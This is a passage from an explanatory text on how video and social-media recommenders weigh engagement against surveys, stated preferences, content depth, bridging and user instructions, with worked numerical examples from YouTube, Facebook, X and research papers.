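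Traverse and colleagues correct for this by training a model to predict who will respond and weighting each answer by one divided by that probability. In the example, an answer from a frequent user counts 25 times and one from an occasional user 100 times, which brings the average back to 60 percent. In live tests, ranking with the corrected predictions raised satisfaction. The correction works only for differences that show up in the model's data. If annoyed occasional users are less likely to respond than contented ones who look the same in the data, the average will still be too high.

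*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) pools what researchers and platform employees knew about such surveys. Five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used predicted answers to surveys about individual items. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, which means they accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation. Such predictions can still help in ranking, because a single rating depends partly on the person's mood, and averages over many people are steadier. But the models also use engagement to make their predictions, so weak predictions may add little to the engagement data the platform already had.

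Surveys have an advantage over likes because a creator can ask viewers for likes but can't choose who gets a survey. Cunningham and colleagues point out that engagement comes disproportionately from a small group of very active users, whereas a platform can send surveys at random.

Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had trouble getting answers other than four or five on a five-point scale, which would make four stars a low bar for "valued". To avoid this, one YouTube survey offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Participants also got different answers when they asked whether people liked a post than when they asked whether it was "good for the world". According to former Facebook employees, the company chose the second question because the answers correlated with its other measures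 of misinformation. A platform can therefore choose a question that produces the ranking it already wanted, then say that users asked for that ranking.

Surveys that ask a suitable question can reduce some of the harm that engagement metrics don't capture. When Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 percent in a 15-day test.

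### Several predictions in one ranker

YouTube ranks videos by other signals as well as valued watch time. Kumthekar and colleagues describe a 2019 ranker for the "Up Next" list that predicts each kind of viewer response separately. They divide the responses into engagement, such as clicks and time spent watching, and what they call satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and survey ratings.

It would be cheapest to make all the predictions with one network that shares its inner layers. But clicks and ratings can depend on different things, and training the shared layers to predict one can make them worse at the other. Separate networks would avoid this, at the cost of much more computation. The YouTube engineers compromised with a *multi-gate mixture of experts*. An expert is a small network, and every prediction task can use all of them, but in its own proportions. For task *k*, the combined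 output is

*f*<sup>*k*</sup>(*x*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *g*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*k*</sup>(*x*) · *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)

where *x* describes the viewer, the current video and the candidate, *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the output of expert *i*, and *g*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*k*</sup> is the share of attention that task *k* gives to that expert. The shares for each task add up to 1, and the ranker learns them from data. A final layer turns *f*<sup>*k*</sup> into the prediction *y*<sub>*k*</sub>, such as the probability of a like. After training, the satisfaction tasks relied mostly on a few of the experts, while engagement tasks shared several with one another.

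In about a fifth of training runs, the gates gave almost no weight to most of the experts. The engineers prevented this by randomly switching experts off 10 percent of the time during training.

They compared the new design with the shared-layer version in live tests. They measured engagement by time spent watching recommended videos and satisfaction by survey ratings.

| Ranker | Multiplications per prediction | Engagement | Satisfaction |
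|---|---|---|---|
| Shared layers | 3.7 million | baseline | baseline |
| Shared layers, larger | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| 4 experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| 8 experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Enlarging the old network alone produced more than half of the best version's gain in satisfaction. Still, the expert networks improved both engagement and satisfaction at either size. Better predictions can therefore help with both goals, but a platform must still decide how to rank two videos when one is predicted to be more engaging and the other more satisfying.

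### Correcting for position in the list

People click more often on the video at the top of a list, partly because it is at the top, so a ranker trained on those clicks will overrate the videos that the previous ranker favoured.

The 2019 ranker separates the two effects with a small side network that takes the video's position and the type of device as inputs. During training, the system adds the side network's output to the main network's, with both expressed as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a click). Suppose that viewers click on a video 10 percent of the time at the top of the list and 4 percent of the time near the bottom, which correspond to log-odds of −2.20 and −3.18. If the side network contributes 0.98 for the top position and nothing for the lower one, the main network can estimate −3.18 in both places. When the system ranks new videos, it leaves the position blank, so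 a video gets no credit for where it might appear. The engineers also hid the position in 10 percent of the training examples to keep the model from relying on it too heavily.

Correcting for position bias raised the engagement metric by 0.24 percent, while treating position as an ordinary input lowered it by 0.07 percent. The correction removes one distortion from the click data, but it does not help determine whether a video was worth clicking on.

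### How one weight reverses an order

Kumthekar and colleagues combine the predictions for each video by what they call weighted multiplication, which one can write as

score = *y*<sub>1</sub><sup>*w*<sub>1</sub></sup> × *y*<sub>2</sub><sup>*w*<sub>2</sub></sup> × … × *y*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*w*<sub>*n*</sub></sup>

A weight of zero removes a prediction from the score, and a larger weight makes differences in that prediction affect the score more. Many other platforms multiply each prediction by its weight and add the results.

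For the four videos, let *y*<sub>1</sub> be expected watch time, which has a weight of 1, and let *y*<sub>2</sub> be the share of viewers who would give four or five stars. The table shows each video's score at different weights on satisfaction.

| Video | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C. Long conspiracy documentary | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| D. Tutorial | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
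| B. Real match highlights | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| A. Match highlights, falsely labelled | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A weight of 0 gives plain watch time, and a weight of 1 gives valued watch time. Above a weight of about 1.75, the tutorial ranks ahead of the documentary, although the videos and their viewers are the same.

The documentary loses its lead because some of its viewers dislike it, not because it makes false claims. If 90 percent of its viewers were satisfied, as with the tutorial, it would score twice as high as the tutorial at every weight. Weights can set how many minutes a star is worth, but they can't make the score reflect accuracy if none of the predictions measures it.

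### Who sets the weights

In 2019, YouTube's engineers set the weights by hand, looking for the best results on both engagement and satisfaction. When one setting does better on watch time and another does better on ratings, somebody has to decide how much of one measure to give up for the other.

By 2024, YouTube had automated part of this work. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a small neural network that replaced a hand-designed formula, whose settings the company had been tuning by automated search. The network takes the predictions of behaviour as inputs and learns how to combine them. YouTube launched it beside playing videos first, then on the homepage and in Shorts. The main part of the score is

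score = *p*<sub>click</sub> / (*p*<sub>click</sub> + *p*<sub>leave</sub>) × (*R*<sub>click</sub> − *R*<sub>leave</sub>)

When a viewer looks at a video in the list, *p*<sub>click</sub> is the chance that they click on it and *p*<sub>leave</sub> is the chance that they abandon the list. *R*<sub>click</sub> is the expected total reward after a click, mainly a measure of satisfaction with what they watch. *R*<sub>leave</sub> is the expected reward after they abandon the list, which isn't zero because they may return through the homepage.

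Suppose the first factor is 0.5 for video P and 0.3 for video Q, and *R*<sub>click</sub> is 10 for P and 14 for Q. If *R*<sub>leave</sub> is zero, P scores 5 and Q scores 4.2. If *R*<sub>leave</sub> is 6, P scores 2 and Q scores 2.4, so Q ranks first. A viewer who would have a fairly good time anyway gains more from an occasional excellent video than from a frequent decent one.

When Wu and colleagues set *R*<sub>leave</sub> to zero, the satisfaction credited to suggestions beside videos rose by 0.2 percent, but the total across YouTube fell by 0.46 percent. The suggestions were being credited with viewing that would otherwise have happened elsewhere on the site. The same argument applies to life outside YouTube, but the formula doesn't count the value of that time in itself. If a viewer closes the app and gets a good night's sleep, this adds to *R*<sub>leave</sub> only if it leads to more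 satisfied viewing later.

Engineers set a minimum degree to which the ranking must agree with each secondary objective, and the software finds weights that meet these minimums while disturbing the main objective as little as possible. This made the trade-offs more stable. A change to the model's design that shifted one secondary objective by 13.15 percent under fixed weights shifted it by only 1.46 percent under the new method. People still choose the main objective and tune the constraints in live experiments.

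The length of those experiments affects which weights platforms choose. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically decide on a launch after one or two weeks, though they may keep a comparison group without the new features for 6 to 12 months. When YouTube demoted tabloid videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but eventually rose, so a two-week test judged by watch time would probably have led YouTube to reject the change. At Facebook, people whose feeds used fewer quality signals were more active after one month but less active after two years.

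Running every test for two years isn't practical either. A feed may have hundreds of weights and adjustments, and engineers can try only a few combinations. They can estimate from existing data which kinds of engagement predict that people will keep using the service, but people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in many other ways. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to solve this.

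### Keeping rare answers from getting lost

If survey answers make up one training example in 10,000, a network trained on all the examples together will learn almost entirely from the others. Recent systems deal with this in different ways.

Christakopoulou and colleagues use predicted ratings to fill in the missing ones. Their recommender chooses candidates by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines engagement and a predicted satisfaction score for every item a person has consumed. This brings satisfaction into the candidate stage, so that the ranker receives better videos. The part of the network that predicts ratings uses what the rest has learned about people and items, but the engineers prevent its training from changing the rest. In live tests, people had more satisfying experiences and fewer unsatisfying ones. Likes rose and dislikes fell, although the reward didn't target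 them directly.

Kuaishou's system, which Li and colleagues describe, uses the answers in the ranker itself and keeps learning as new ones arrive. The main network learns from behaviour which of two videos a person responds to more. A small additional network learns from the questionnaires which of two videos a person would call satisfying. A third part of the training then pushes the main network towards the satisfying one. The whole system minimises

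L = L<sub>behaviour</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub> L<sub>survey</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> L<sub>alignment</sub>

so λ<sub>2</sub> controls how strongly the survey answers pull on the ranking. It does the work of a weight in the final score, but during training.

Kuaishou tested this for seven days in two parts of its service. Satisfied answers rose by 0.93 and 0.53 percent, and dissatisfied ones fell by 0.65 and 1.13 percent. Watch time also rose, by 0.56 and 0.46 percent, and time in the app by 0.40 and 0.34 percent. Kuaishou put the system into production, but because every measure improved, the test can't show what the company would have done if satisfaction had risen and app time had fallen.

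YouTube's current practice is known only in outline. YouTube says on its help pages that its algorithm aims to help people find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". It names surveys, likes, dislikes and the "Not interested" button among the signals, but doesn't publish their weights.

Ratings of single videos also miss problems with the feed as a whole. A 2023 YouTube survey let people report that their homepage had too many clickbait videos or too few new topics. Such questions could detect the harm from fifty dieting videos in a row, which separate ratings of each video might miss. But Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking rarely affect people's satisfaction with a platform enough for a normal test to detect, and that effects on well-being or polarisation usually stay below 0.05 standard deviations. A small average effect can also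 hide large effects on a few people, such as those with eating disorders.

### Inferring value from behaviour

Another approach is to estimate from data how strongly each kind of behaviour indicates value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this for notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users. They treated value as a hidden variable and tied it to one action with a clear meaning, which they called an anchor. Their anchor was pressing the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody does on a notification they value.

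A simplified example with invented numbers shows how an anchor helps. Suppose people press the button on 2 percent of the notifications they don't value and never on the others. Among notifications that led to a reply, they press it 0.1 percent of the time. Then they didn't value 0.1/2, or 5 percent, of those notifications and valued the other 95 percent. If they press it 0.7 percent of the time after a click, they didn't value 35 percent of the notifications they clicked, so a click is much weaker evidence of value than a reply.

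The real model is more complicated because people often click on something to find out whether they like it, and only then press "See less often". When Milli and colleagues left out this connection between the two actions, a click counted as evidence against value, with a probability of 0.32, where 0.5 would mean no information. With the connection included, the model gave these estimates.

| Behaviour | Probability that the user valued the notification |
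|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.77 |
| Stayed more than 6 seconds | 0.80 |
| Replied | 0.93 |
| Retweeted | 0.95 |
| Stayed more than 20 seconds | 0.99 |

The model can also learn from combinations of signals, which a fixed weight for each behaviour would not allow. A long session in the app was strong evidence of value (0.91) if the notification had brought the person there from their phone's home screen, but not if they were already in the app (0.64).

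The numbers look sensible but depend on assumptions. Milli and colleagues assumed that notifications sent at random had no value and that half of those chosen by Twitter's algorithm did, so the results rely partly on the old algorithm having chosen well. They warn that if it had been optimising for clicks, people might click more on its choices for reasons unrelated to value. People may also spend twenty seconds on a post because it angers or confuses them. Milli and colleagues didn't test whether people were happier with a feed ranked this way.

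Other evidence supports using negative feedback. Facebook found that people use negative reactions only about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. Yet when it added predicted dislikes to its ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose 3.3 percent and viral inflammatory content fell 8 to 10 percent. Negative feedback buttons are easier to abuse than surveys, since groups can coordinate to hide or report posts they oppose. Some platforms limit how much any one user's feedback counts.

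### Engagement and stated preference on X

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared an engagement ranking with one based on what people said they wanted, which none of the systems above does directly. The study used Twitter, now X, whose ranker at the time combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

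In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One contained the first ten tweets in the person's algorithmic feed, and the other the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it and what emotions it expressed. If the tweet was political, they also said how it made them feel about each side.

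The table gives the difference between the algorithmic and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Algorithmic compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
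| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed, so the feed that increased engagement was not the one whose political tweets people said they preferred. Both sets of tweets depended on whom people followed, so their taste in accounts alone can't explain the extra anger.

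Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preference. For each person, they scored roughly twenty tweets as 1 if the person wanted to see such tweets, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want to see them, then kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, and they made people happier.

The drawback is that the feed became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. People's feelings about the two sides weren't significantly better than with the engagement ranking. Asking people what they want can therefore give them a more pleasant feed that shows them less of what their opponents think.

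This may partly be because there were only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Nobody has published an equivalent experiment on YouTube.

The team also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side, instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side. But the users had rated the tied tweets equally, so the preference for civility came from the researchers.

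## Proposals to rank by quality, lasting benefit or the viewer's instructions

Breaking ties in favour of civil tweets gave the feed a goal that came from neither clicks nor ratings. Other proposals go further. Some score the videos themselves or evaluate a feed by how people feel about it weeks later. Others let viewers, or other people the feed affects, give it instructions. Much of the evidence comes from simulations or from news, films and tweets, so it may not apply to a video platform.

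### Scoring a video's depth

A ranker could reward videos that help people understand something. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a seven-level Content Depth Score in *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*.

| Level | What the video mainly does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Amuses, impresses or moves the viewer |
| 1 | States a point without explaining it |
| 2 | Explains a single idea |
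| 3 | Shows how to do something |
| 4 | Explains causes or how something works |
| 5 | Weighs evidence or competing explanations |
| 6 | Builds a general principle that applies elsewhere |

A language model assigns the level from the video's caption, category and transcript, without its pictures or sound. Five people first scored a sample, and the model the researchers chose gave the same level as the five people's combined score 78 percent of the time. The model then scored about 150,000 short videos from a public dataset that records a week of viewing by 10,000 people.

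Deng and colleagues trained 13 published recommendation models on the behaviour in the dataset, then compared each model's top 20 videos with a random selection. A list's score is its average level divided by six, multiplied here by 100.

| | Random selection | The 13 recommenders |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 6.6 | 6.7 to 7.6 |
| Smaller sample | 6.9 | 6.2 to 8.1 |

A score of 7 corresponds to an average level of about 0.4, so most of these videos were entertainment with little explanation. (Some got a zero only because they had too little speech for the model to judge.)

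On the full dataset, all 13 recommenders chose slightly deeper videos than random selection would, so these numbers don't support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that recommenders consistently favour shallow videos. The recommenders' lists were shallow because the catalogue itself was shallow. The catalogue comes from what people watched on a real app, so that app's own ranker, and the creators who adapted to it, may have made it shallow. This comparison can't test that, because the random selection draws on the same videos.

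A platform could use depth in ranking by multiplying expected watch time by, say, 1 + level/6. In the running example, the tutorial would probably be at level 3 and both match videos at level 0. The conspiracy documentary would reach level 4 if it explains how the supposed plot works, or level 5 if it discusses rival explanations. At level 4 its score would rise from 1.10 to 1.83, while the tutorial's would rise from 0.54 to 0.81, so the documentary's lead would grow. The depth score doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, and it would be zero for both a brilliant comedy sketch and a dull one.

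Some tricks would not help creators. When the researchers padded transcripts with meaningless words, few scores changed, and giving shallow videos the category label of deeper ones never raised their level. But when the researchers gave 46 deep videos a label typical of shallow ones, about a quarter dropped by one or two levels, although their content was the same. The tests didn't cover a more likely trick, which is to have a language model write a script that sounds like an explanation.

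### Choosing the mix of subjects

A platform could instead decide what share of its recommendations should go to each category. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, do this without retraining the recommender. Their method, called NAILS, takes the predicted probability that a person will choose an item and multiplies it by

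target share of the item's category / current share of that category

It then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose entertainment and sport together make up 80 percent of a platform's recommendations, and education and news 10 percent each, but the platform wants 60, 20 and 20 percent. The calculation for one viewer might look like this.

| Video | Original probability | Multiplier | New probability |
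|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Match highlights | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| Science lecture | 0.12 | 2 | 0.24 |
| News report | 0.08 | 2 | 0.16 |

The lecture moves ahead of the highlights, but the comedy clip stays first because this viewer likes comedy. Someone with almost no interest in lectures would still see few of them, since twice a tiny probability is still small. A setting λ between 0 and 1 mixes the new probabilities with the old ones. At λ = 0.5, the lecture would have a probability of 0.18 and stay behind the highlights.

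Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on past data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, with more than a million readers. One target was the mix of articles the paper's editors had made available, and another gave every category an equal share. They measured the gap between a list and its target with a statistic that is zero for a perfect match. For the editors' mix, NAILS reduced the average gap in individual readers' lists only from 3.80 to 3.42, while an older method, CaliRec, reduced it to 0.50. But NAILS is designed to match the target across all readers combined, and by that measure it came closer to the editors' mix than CaliRec did. CaliRec came closer to equal shares.

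Moving towards the editors' mix also made the recommender better at predicting clicks, whereas moving towards equal shares generally made it worse. The effect on engagement therefore depends a lot on the target. A newspaper can use its editors' choices as the target, but YouTube would have to decide for itself what share of viewing should be news. Creators would also have a reason to label their videos as whichever category the platform was boosting. Even with honest labels, a tutorial and a conspiracy documentary might both count as education.

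### Waiting to see what lasts

Platforms can also reward recommendations that improve *retention*, the share of users still using a service after some period, such as a month. Retention can reveal damage that session length does not, as when the impulsive viewer in the earlier model deletes the app.

A viewer who returns whenever a session's net benefit is positive will come back whether that benefit is 10 or 1. Retention therefore shows, at best, that visits are better than nothing. Even that assumes viewers decide deliberately when to open the app. Many people open one out of habit, for example while waiting for a bus, much as smokers keep returning to cigarettes.

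Retention is also slow to measure, so engineers look for early indicators that predict it. Suppose last year's records show that 50 percent of people who used the app on 5 of their first 14 days were still using it a year later, compared with 80 percent of those who used it on 10 days. Each extra day corresponds to an increase of 6 percentage points in retention. If a new ranker raises the average by half a day in a two-week test, engineers would forecast a 3-point increase in retention.

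The forecast is right only if the ranker affects retention solely through the number of days. A ranker that favours serials with a daily cliffhanger might bring people back every day for two weeks and then tire them out. The Facebook feeds with fewer quality signals had a similar early gain and later loss. Engineers can add further indicators, such as the variety of subjects someone watches, but a ranker can raise these proxies too without helping anyone.

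Another option is to ask people later how happy they are with their recommendations. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) suggests showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and viewing, and giving them time to reflect before they answer. The industry has made some use of versions of this "regret test". *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon) also proposes letting people set their ideal split between topics such as politics, sport and education, and having the recommender move towards it. The NAILS calculation could do this with a separate target for each person.

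A monthly rating is more likely to reflect a viewer's considered judgment than a one-tap question during a video, but it is hard to turn into a ranking score. Someone who watches 20 videos a day will have seen 600 by the end of the month, and a single low rating doesn't show which of them were the problem.

The platform could still use the ratings to choose between rankers in an A/B test. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations takes about 16/*d*² answers in each group. A difference of 0.05 would take 6,400 answers, so with a response rate of 2 percent the platform would have to ask 320,000 people per group. For a difference of 0.01, it would have to ask 8 million per group. YouTube is one of the few companies that could do this. The platform would still have to correct for the unrepresentative responses described earlier and run the test for at least a month.

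### Taking chances on unusual videos

Exploration, as described earlier, tests whether a video can attract clicks. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) argue in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* that it can also find videos that a few people will love.

In their model, the platform shows two items at a time and the viewer picks one or does something else. Popular items have an average value of 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − *p*)/*p* to a small fraction *p* of viewers and −1 to the rest. If *p* is 0.01, one viewer in a hundred values niche items at 99. The platform doesn't know who these viewers are. Each value also has a random part, so people don't always choose the same way.

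When *p* is small enough, the platform gets the most engagement by showing two popular items every time. The alternative policy starts with one popular item and one niche item. After each choice, it re-estimates the chance that this viewer is a niche fan and switches to two popular items if the estimate falls below *p*.

Replacing one of two popular items with a niche one makes a viewer only slightly less likely to pick something, because a popular item is still available. By the paper's formulas, a viewer who dislikes niche items picks something 84 percent of the time when both items are popular and 76 percent of the time when one is niche. Such a viewer picks the niche item only 9 percent of the time, so the platform usually stops offering them niche items after one round.

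The results depend on the discount factor, here written δ, which is higher for a more patient platform.

| δ | Change in engagement | Change in value to viewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The 50 percent gain depends on the assumption that the rarer niche fans are, the more they love niche items, although a patient platform seems to get it easily and without measuring how much people value anything. If one viewer in a hundred valued niche items at 3 instead of 99, the average gain would be less than 1 percent. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a platform that knows none of these values. The pattern often held, again when a few viewers valued niche items very highly.

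The argument suits a homepage better than a short-video feed. Under the same formulas, when only one item is on the screen, the viewer watches a popular item 73 percent of the time and a disliked niche item 27 percent of the time, so showing the niche item loses more than half of that round's engagement. A rare, intense preference also isn't necessarily a good one, since the conspiracy documentary is a niche item that a few people love.

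### Bridging

*Bridging* favours items that people who usually disagree both approve of. X uses it to decide which Community Notes, short corrections written by users, appear under a post, and YouTube began testing similar notes under videos in 2024. A simple version treats each person's approval of an item as

approval = common appeal + side × slant

where *side* is −1 for one camp and +1 for the other. The system learns from past ratings which people tend to disagree, estimates the two parts for each item, and ranks by the common appeal.

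Suppose 90 percent of left-wing viewers and 10 percent of right-wing viewers approve of a political video. The recommender has shown it to 900 people on the left and 100 on the right, so its overall approval is 82 percent. A second video has 70 percent approval on both sides. Ranking by average approval puts the partisan video first, while bridging gives that video a common appeal of 50 percent and puts it second.

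Text notes are easier to rank by bridging than videos are. People can read a note in seconds, and raters see notes they disagree with. A recommender mostly shows partisan videos to people who already agree, so it would have few ratings from the other side. To get more, it would have to show people videos they are likely to dislike, and a typical viewer spends 22 minutes on the conspiracy documentary. Bridging would also change little for most of YouTube, because videos such as tutorials and piano recitals have no political slant.

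Bridging also rewards agreement rather than accuracy. A video promoting a fake cancer cure could do well if belief in the cure is equally common on the left and right. A careful investigation of one party's corruption might do badly because that party's supporters reject it. Bridging would be most useful for political videos and comments, where the aim is to reduce hostility. It could also help with the stated-preference feed on X, which dropped tweets from the reader's opponents, by rewarding those opponents' more widely liked posts.

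### Do the existing buttons work?

YouTube already lets people reject a recommendation, and two experiments tested what happens when they do. Liu, Wu and Resnick ran 139 automated accounts in August 2022 for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as alt-right politics or criticism of religion, and then repeated a single action 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations.

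For Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension between December 2021 and June 2022. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button, which secretly sent YouTube one of four signals or, in a control group, nothing. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

| Signal sent | Automated accounts: change in the topic's share of the homepage | Volunteers: similar recommendations prevented |
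|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | −88% | 11% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | −77% | 29% |
| Dislike | −45% | 12% |

"Not interested" was the best option in one experiment and the worst in the other. Differences in how the accounts used the button probably explain much of this. The automated accounts pressed it up to 40 times against a single topic and watched nothing else meanwhile. The volunteers who rejected any videos did so about five times on average, on videos of their choice, and kept watching YouTube. Mozilla acknowledges that their later viewing might have justified some of the recommendations that resembled videos they had rejected.

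The studies also measured different things. For the automated accounts, blocking a channel removed almost all of its videos from the homepage, but other channels on the same topic remained. Mozilla counted videos similar to one rejected video. These often come from the same channel, so blocking the channel would prevent more of them. Mozilla also recorded recommendations beside the playing video, where none of the automated accounts' actions had a significant effect.

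YouTube objected to Mozilla's report. In a statement that 9to5Google reprinted, a spokesperson said that the controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable default when someone presses a button once, since a person who rejects one angry video about an election may still want election news. The defence is weaker if someone has rejected the same subject many times. Mozilla proposes that YouTube let people exclude keywords or types of content, and give their feedback more weight than watch time.

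Many people don't know the buttons exist. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American adults and estimated that 56 percent of YouTube users knew about "Not interested" and 35 percent about "Don't recommend channel". Among those who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83 percent had used it. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's controls, points out that a button can have a measurable effect and still do less than its users expect.

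### Asking in plain language

Buttons let people reject what has already appeared. With a language model, they can also ask for what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add the request to the ranking score as another signal:

score = usual score + *w* × *v*(user, item, request)

Here *v* predicts how satisfied the user would be with the item, given the request, and *w* sets how much the request counts relative to predicted engagement. Carroll and colleagues had language models write requests and judge how well films matched them, producing 220,000 examples. They then trained two networks to imitate these judgements, because asking a language model to judge every item for every request would be far too slow. One network turns the request into a vector, the other turns the film into a vector, and the product of the two vectors gives *v*. The system can compute the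 film vectors in advance, so a new request needs only one new vector.

This is fast enough to use in candidate generation as well as ranking. If it is used only in ranking, and someone who has only watched comedy asks for long history lectures, the few hundred candidates may not include any.

In a simulation, Carroll and colleagues picked pairs of film viewers and tried to make one person's recommendations resemble the other's. Filters for genre and decade removed much of the difference between the two lists. A language model writing requests then cut the remaining difference by 30 to 45 percent, but it had access to the target list, which a real user wouldn't have.

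They also ran a trial with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each person spent eight minutes with filters alone and eight minutes with filters plus written requests.

| Measure | Filters only | With requests |
|---|---|---|
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Easy to express preferences (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfied with recommendations (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Marked "interested" | 14% | 16% |
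| Already seen | 15% | 5% |

The differences were statistically significant except the one in the share marked "interested". The paper says that requests improved satisfaction without reducing engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a moderate loss of engagement, and pressing "interested" is not the same as watching a film. The trial also gave the request almost all the weight, with one place in the ranking by request counting as much as about 200 places in the ranking by engagement. A platform that chose *w* by testing for watch time might pick a much smaller value.

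YouTube now lets viewers create feeds from their own instructions. It announced the feature, Custom Feeds, in September 2026 after testing it with some users (Keverenge, 2026, *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up*). Viewers describe a topic, a type of video or a mood and save the result as a separate feed (Sharma, 2026, *YouTube's latest trick lets you build a custom feed*). By late October, signed-in viewers in the United States could save up to three feeds in English, or eight if they paid for Premium. A feed expired after 30 days without use, and YouTube was still tracking the effect on creators' views and revenue (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*). In November, *Want more control over your YouTube homepage?* (Carson, 2026) recommended the tool to readers.

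A viewer's request may change only part of what the system optimises. A feed for woodworking videos can still rank them by watch time, so a padded video could beat a concise one. A system that follows viewers' instructions will also follow harmful ones, such as a teenager's request for extreme diet videos, unless a separate filter blocks them.

### Choosing values from a list

Some people may know that they want a kinder or more informative feed without having a subject in mind. *Alexandria*, a browser extension for X, offers them 78 values such as "Wisdom", "Cheerful" and "Accuracy". To make this list, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) started with 145 values from six academic frameworks, removed those that don't apply to single posts, and merged those that tended to occur together.

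Users give each value a weight *w*<sub>*v*</sub> between −1 and 1. The extension collects about 70 posts from the person's feed, and a language model rates how strongly each post *i* expresses each chosen value, with *r*<sub>*i,v*</sub> equal to 0, 1 or 2. The score is

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *r*<sub>*i,v*</sub> · *w*<sub>*v*</sub>

Suppose someone sets "Cheerful" to 1 and "Accuracy" to 0.5. A very cheerful rumour scores 2, while an accurate but gloomy report scores 1, so the rumour ranks first. Adding the values together lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another, which this person may not have intended.

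In a check on 12 of the values, the model correctly judged whether a post expressed a value 81 percent of the time. Its ratings of how strongly a post expressed a value were closer to the average human rating than one person's usually were. In interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full list to a shorter one from a single framework. Kolluri and colleagues then gave the extension to 257 people, who had ten minutes to adjust their feeds. Those with the full list changed the weights of about half the values on average. They commonly raised "Usefulness" and "Wisdom" and lowered "Spam, Reposts, Bots".

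These results show that people will use such controls and that their choices differ from what X supplies, but not whether anyone kept using the extension or was better off after a month. The extension re-ranks only posts that X's engagement ranker has already selected. To rank videos, the language model would have to judge a whole clip instead of a short text.

### Giving other people a say

Viewers' instructions don't account for harm to other people, such as the shop worker in the prank video or those who live with someone who refuses a vaccine. Platforms have usually dealt with such harms one at a time. Stray and colleagues describe three steps. First, someone identifies a problem, such as clickbait. The company then collects examples and trains a model to recognise it. Finally, engineers adjust the recommender, which they can do by adding the problem to the training objective, launching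 only changes that reduce it, or moving individual items up or down.

Companies have used the same steps to promote things as well. Spotify, for instance, called a playlist fair if it included artists at different levels of popularity. But the process can take months or years for each problem. It starts only when the company notices a problem, so those that affect the designers and their friends are likely to be addressed first. A fix can also cause a new problem that is harder to measure. Stray and colleagues warn that optimising for time in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

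They propose four alternatives:

- **Measures of well-being.** Governments already use surveys that combine how people feel with facts about their lives, and platforms could adapt these to judge a recommender.
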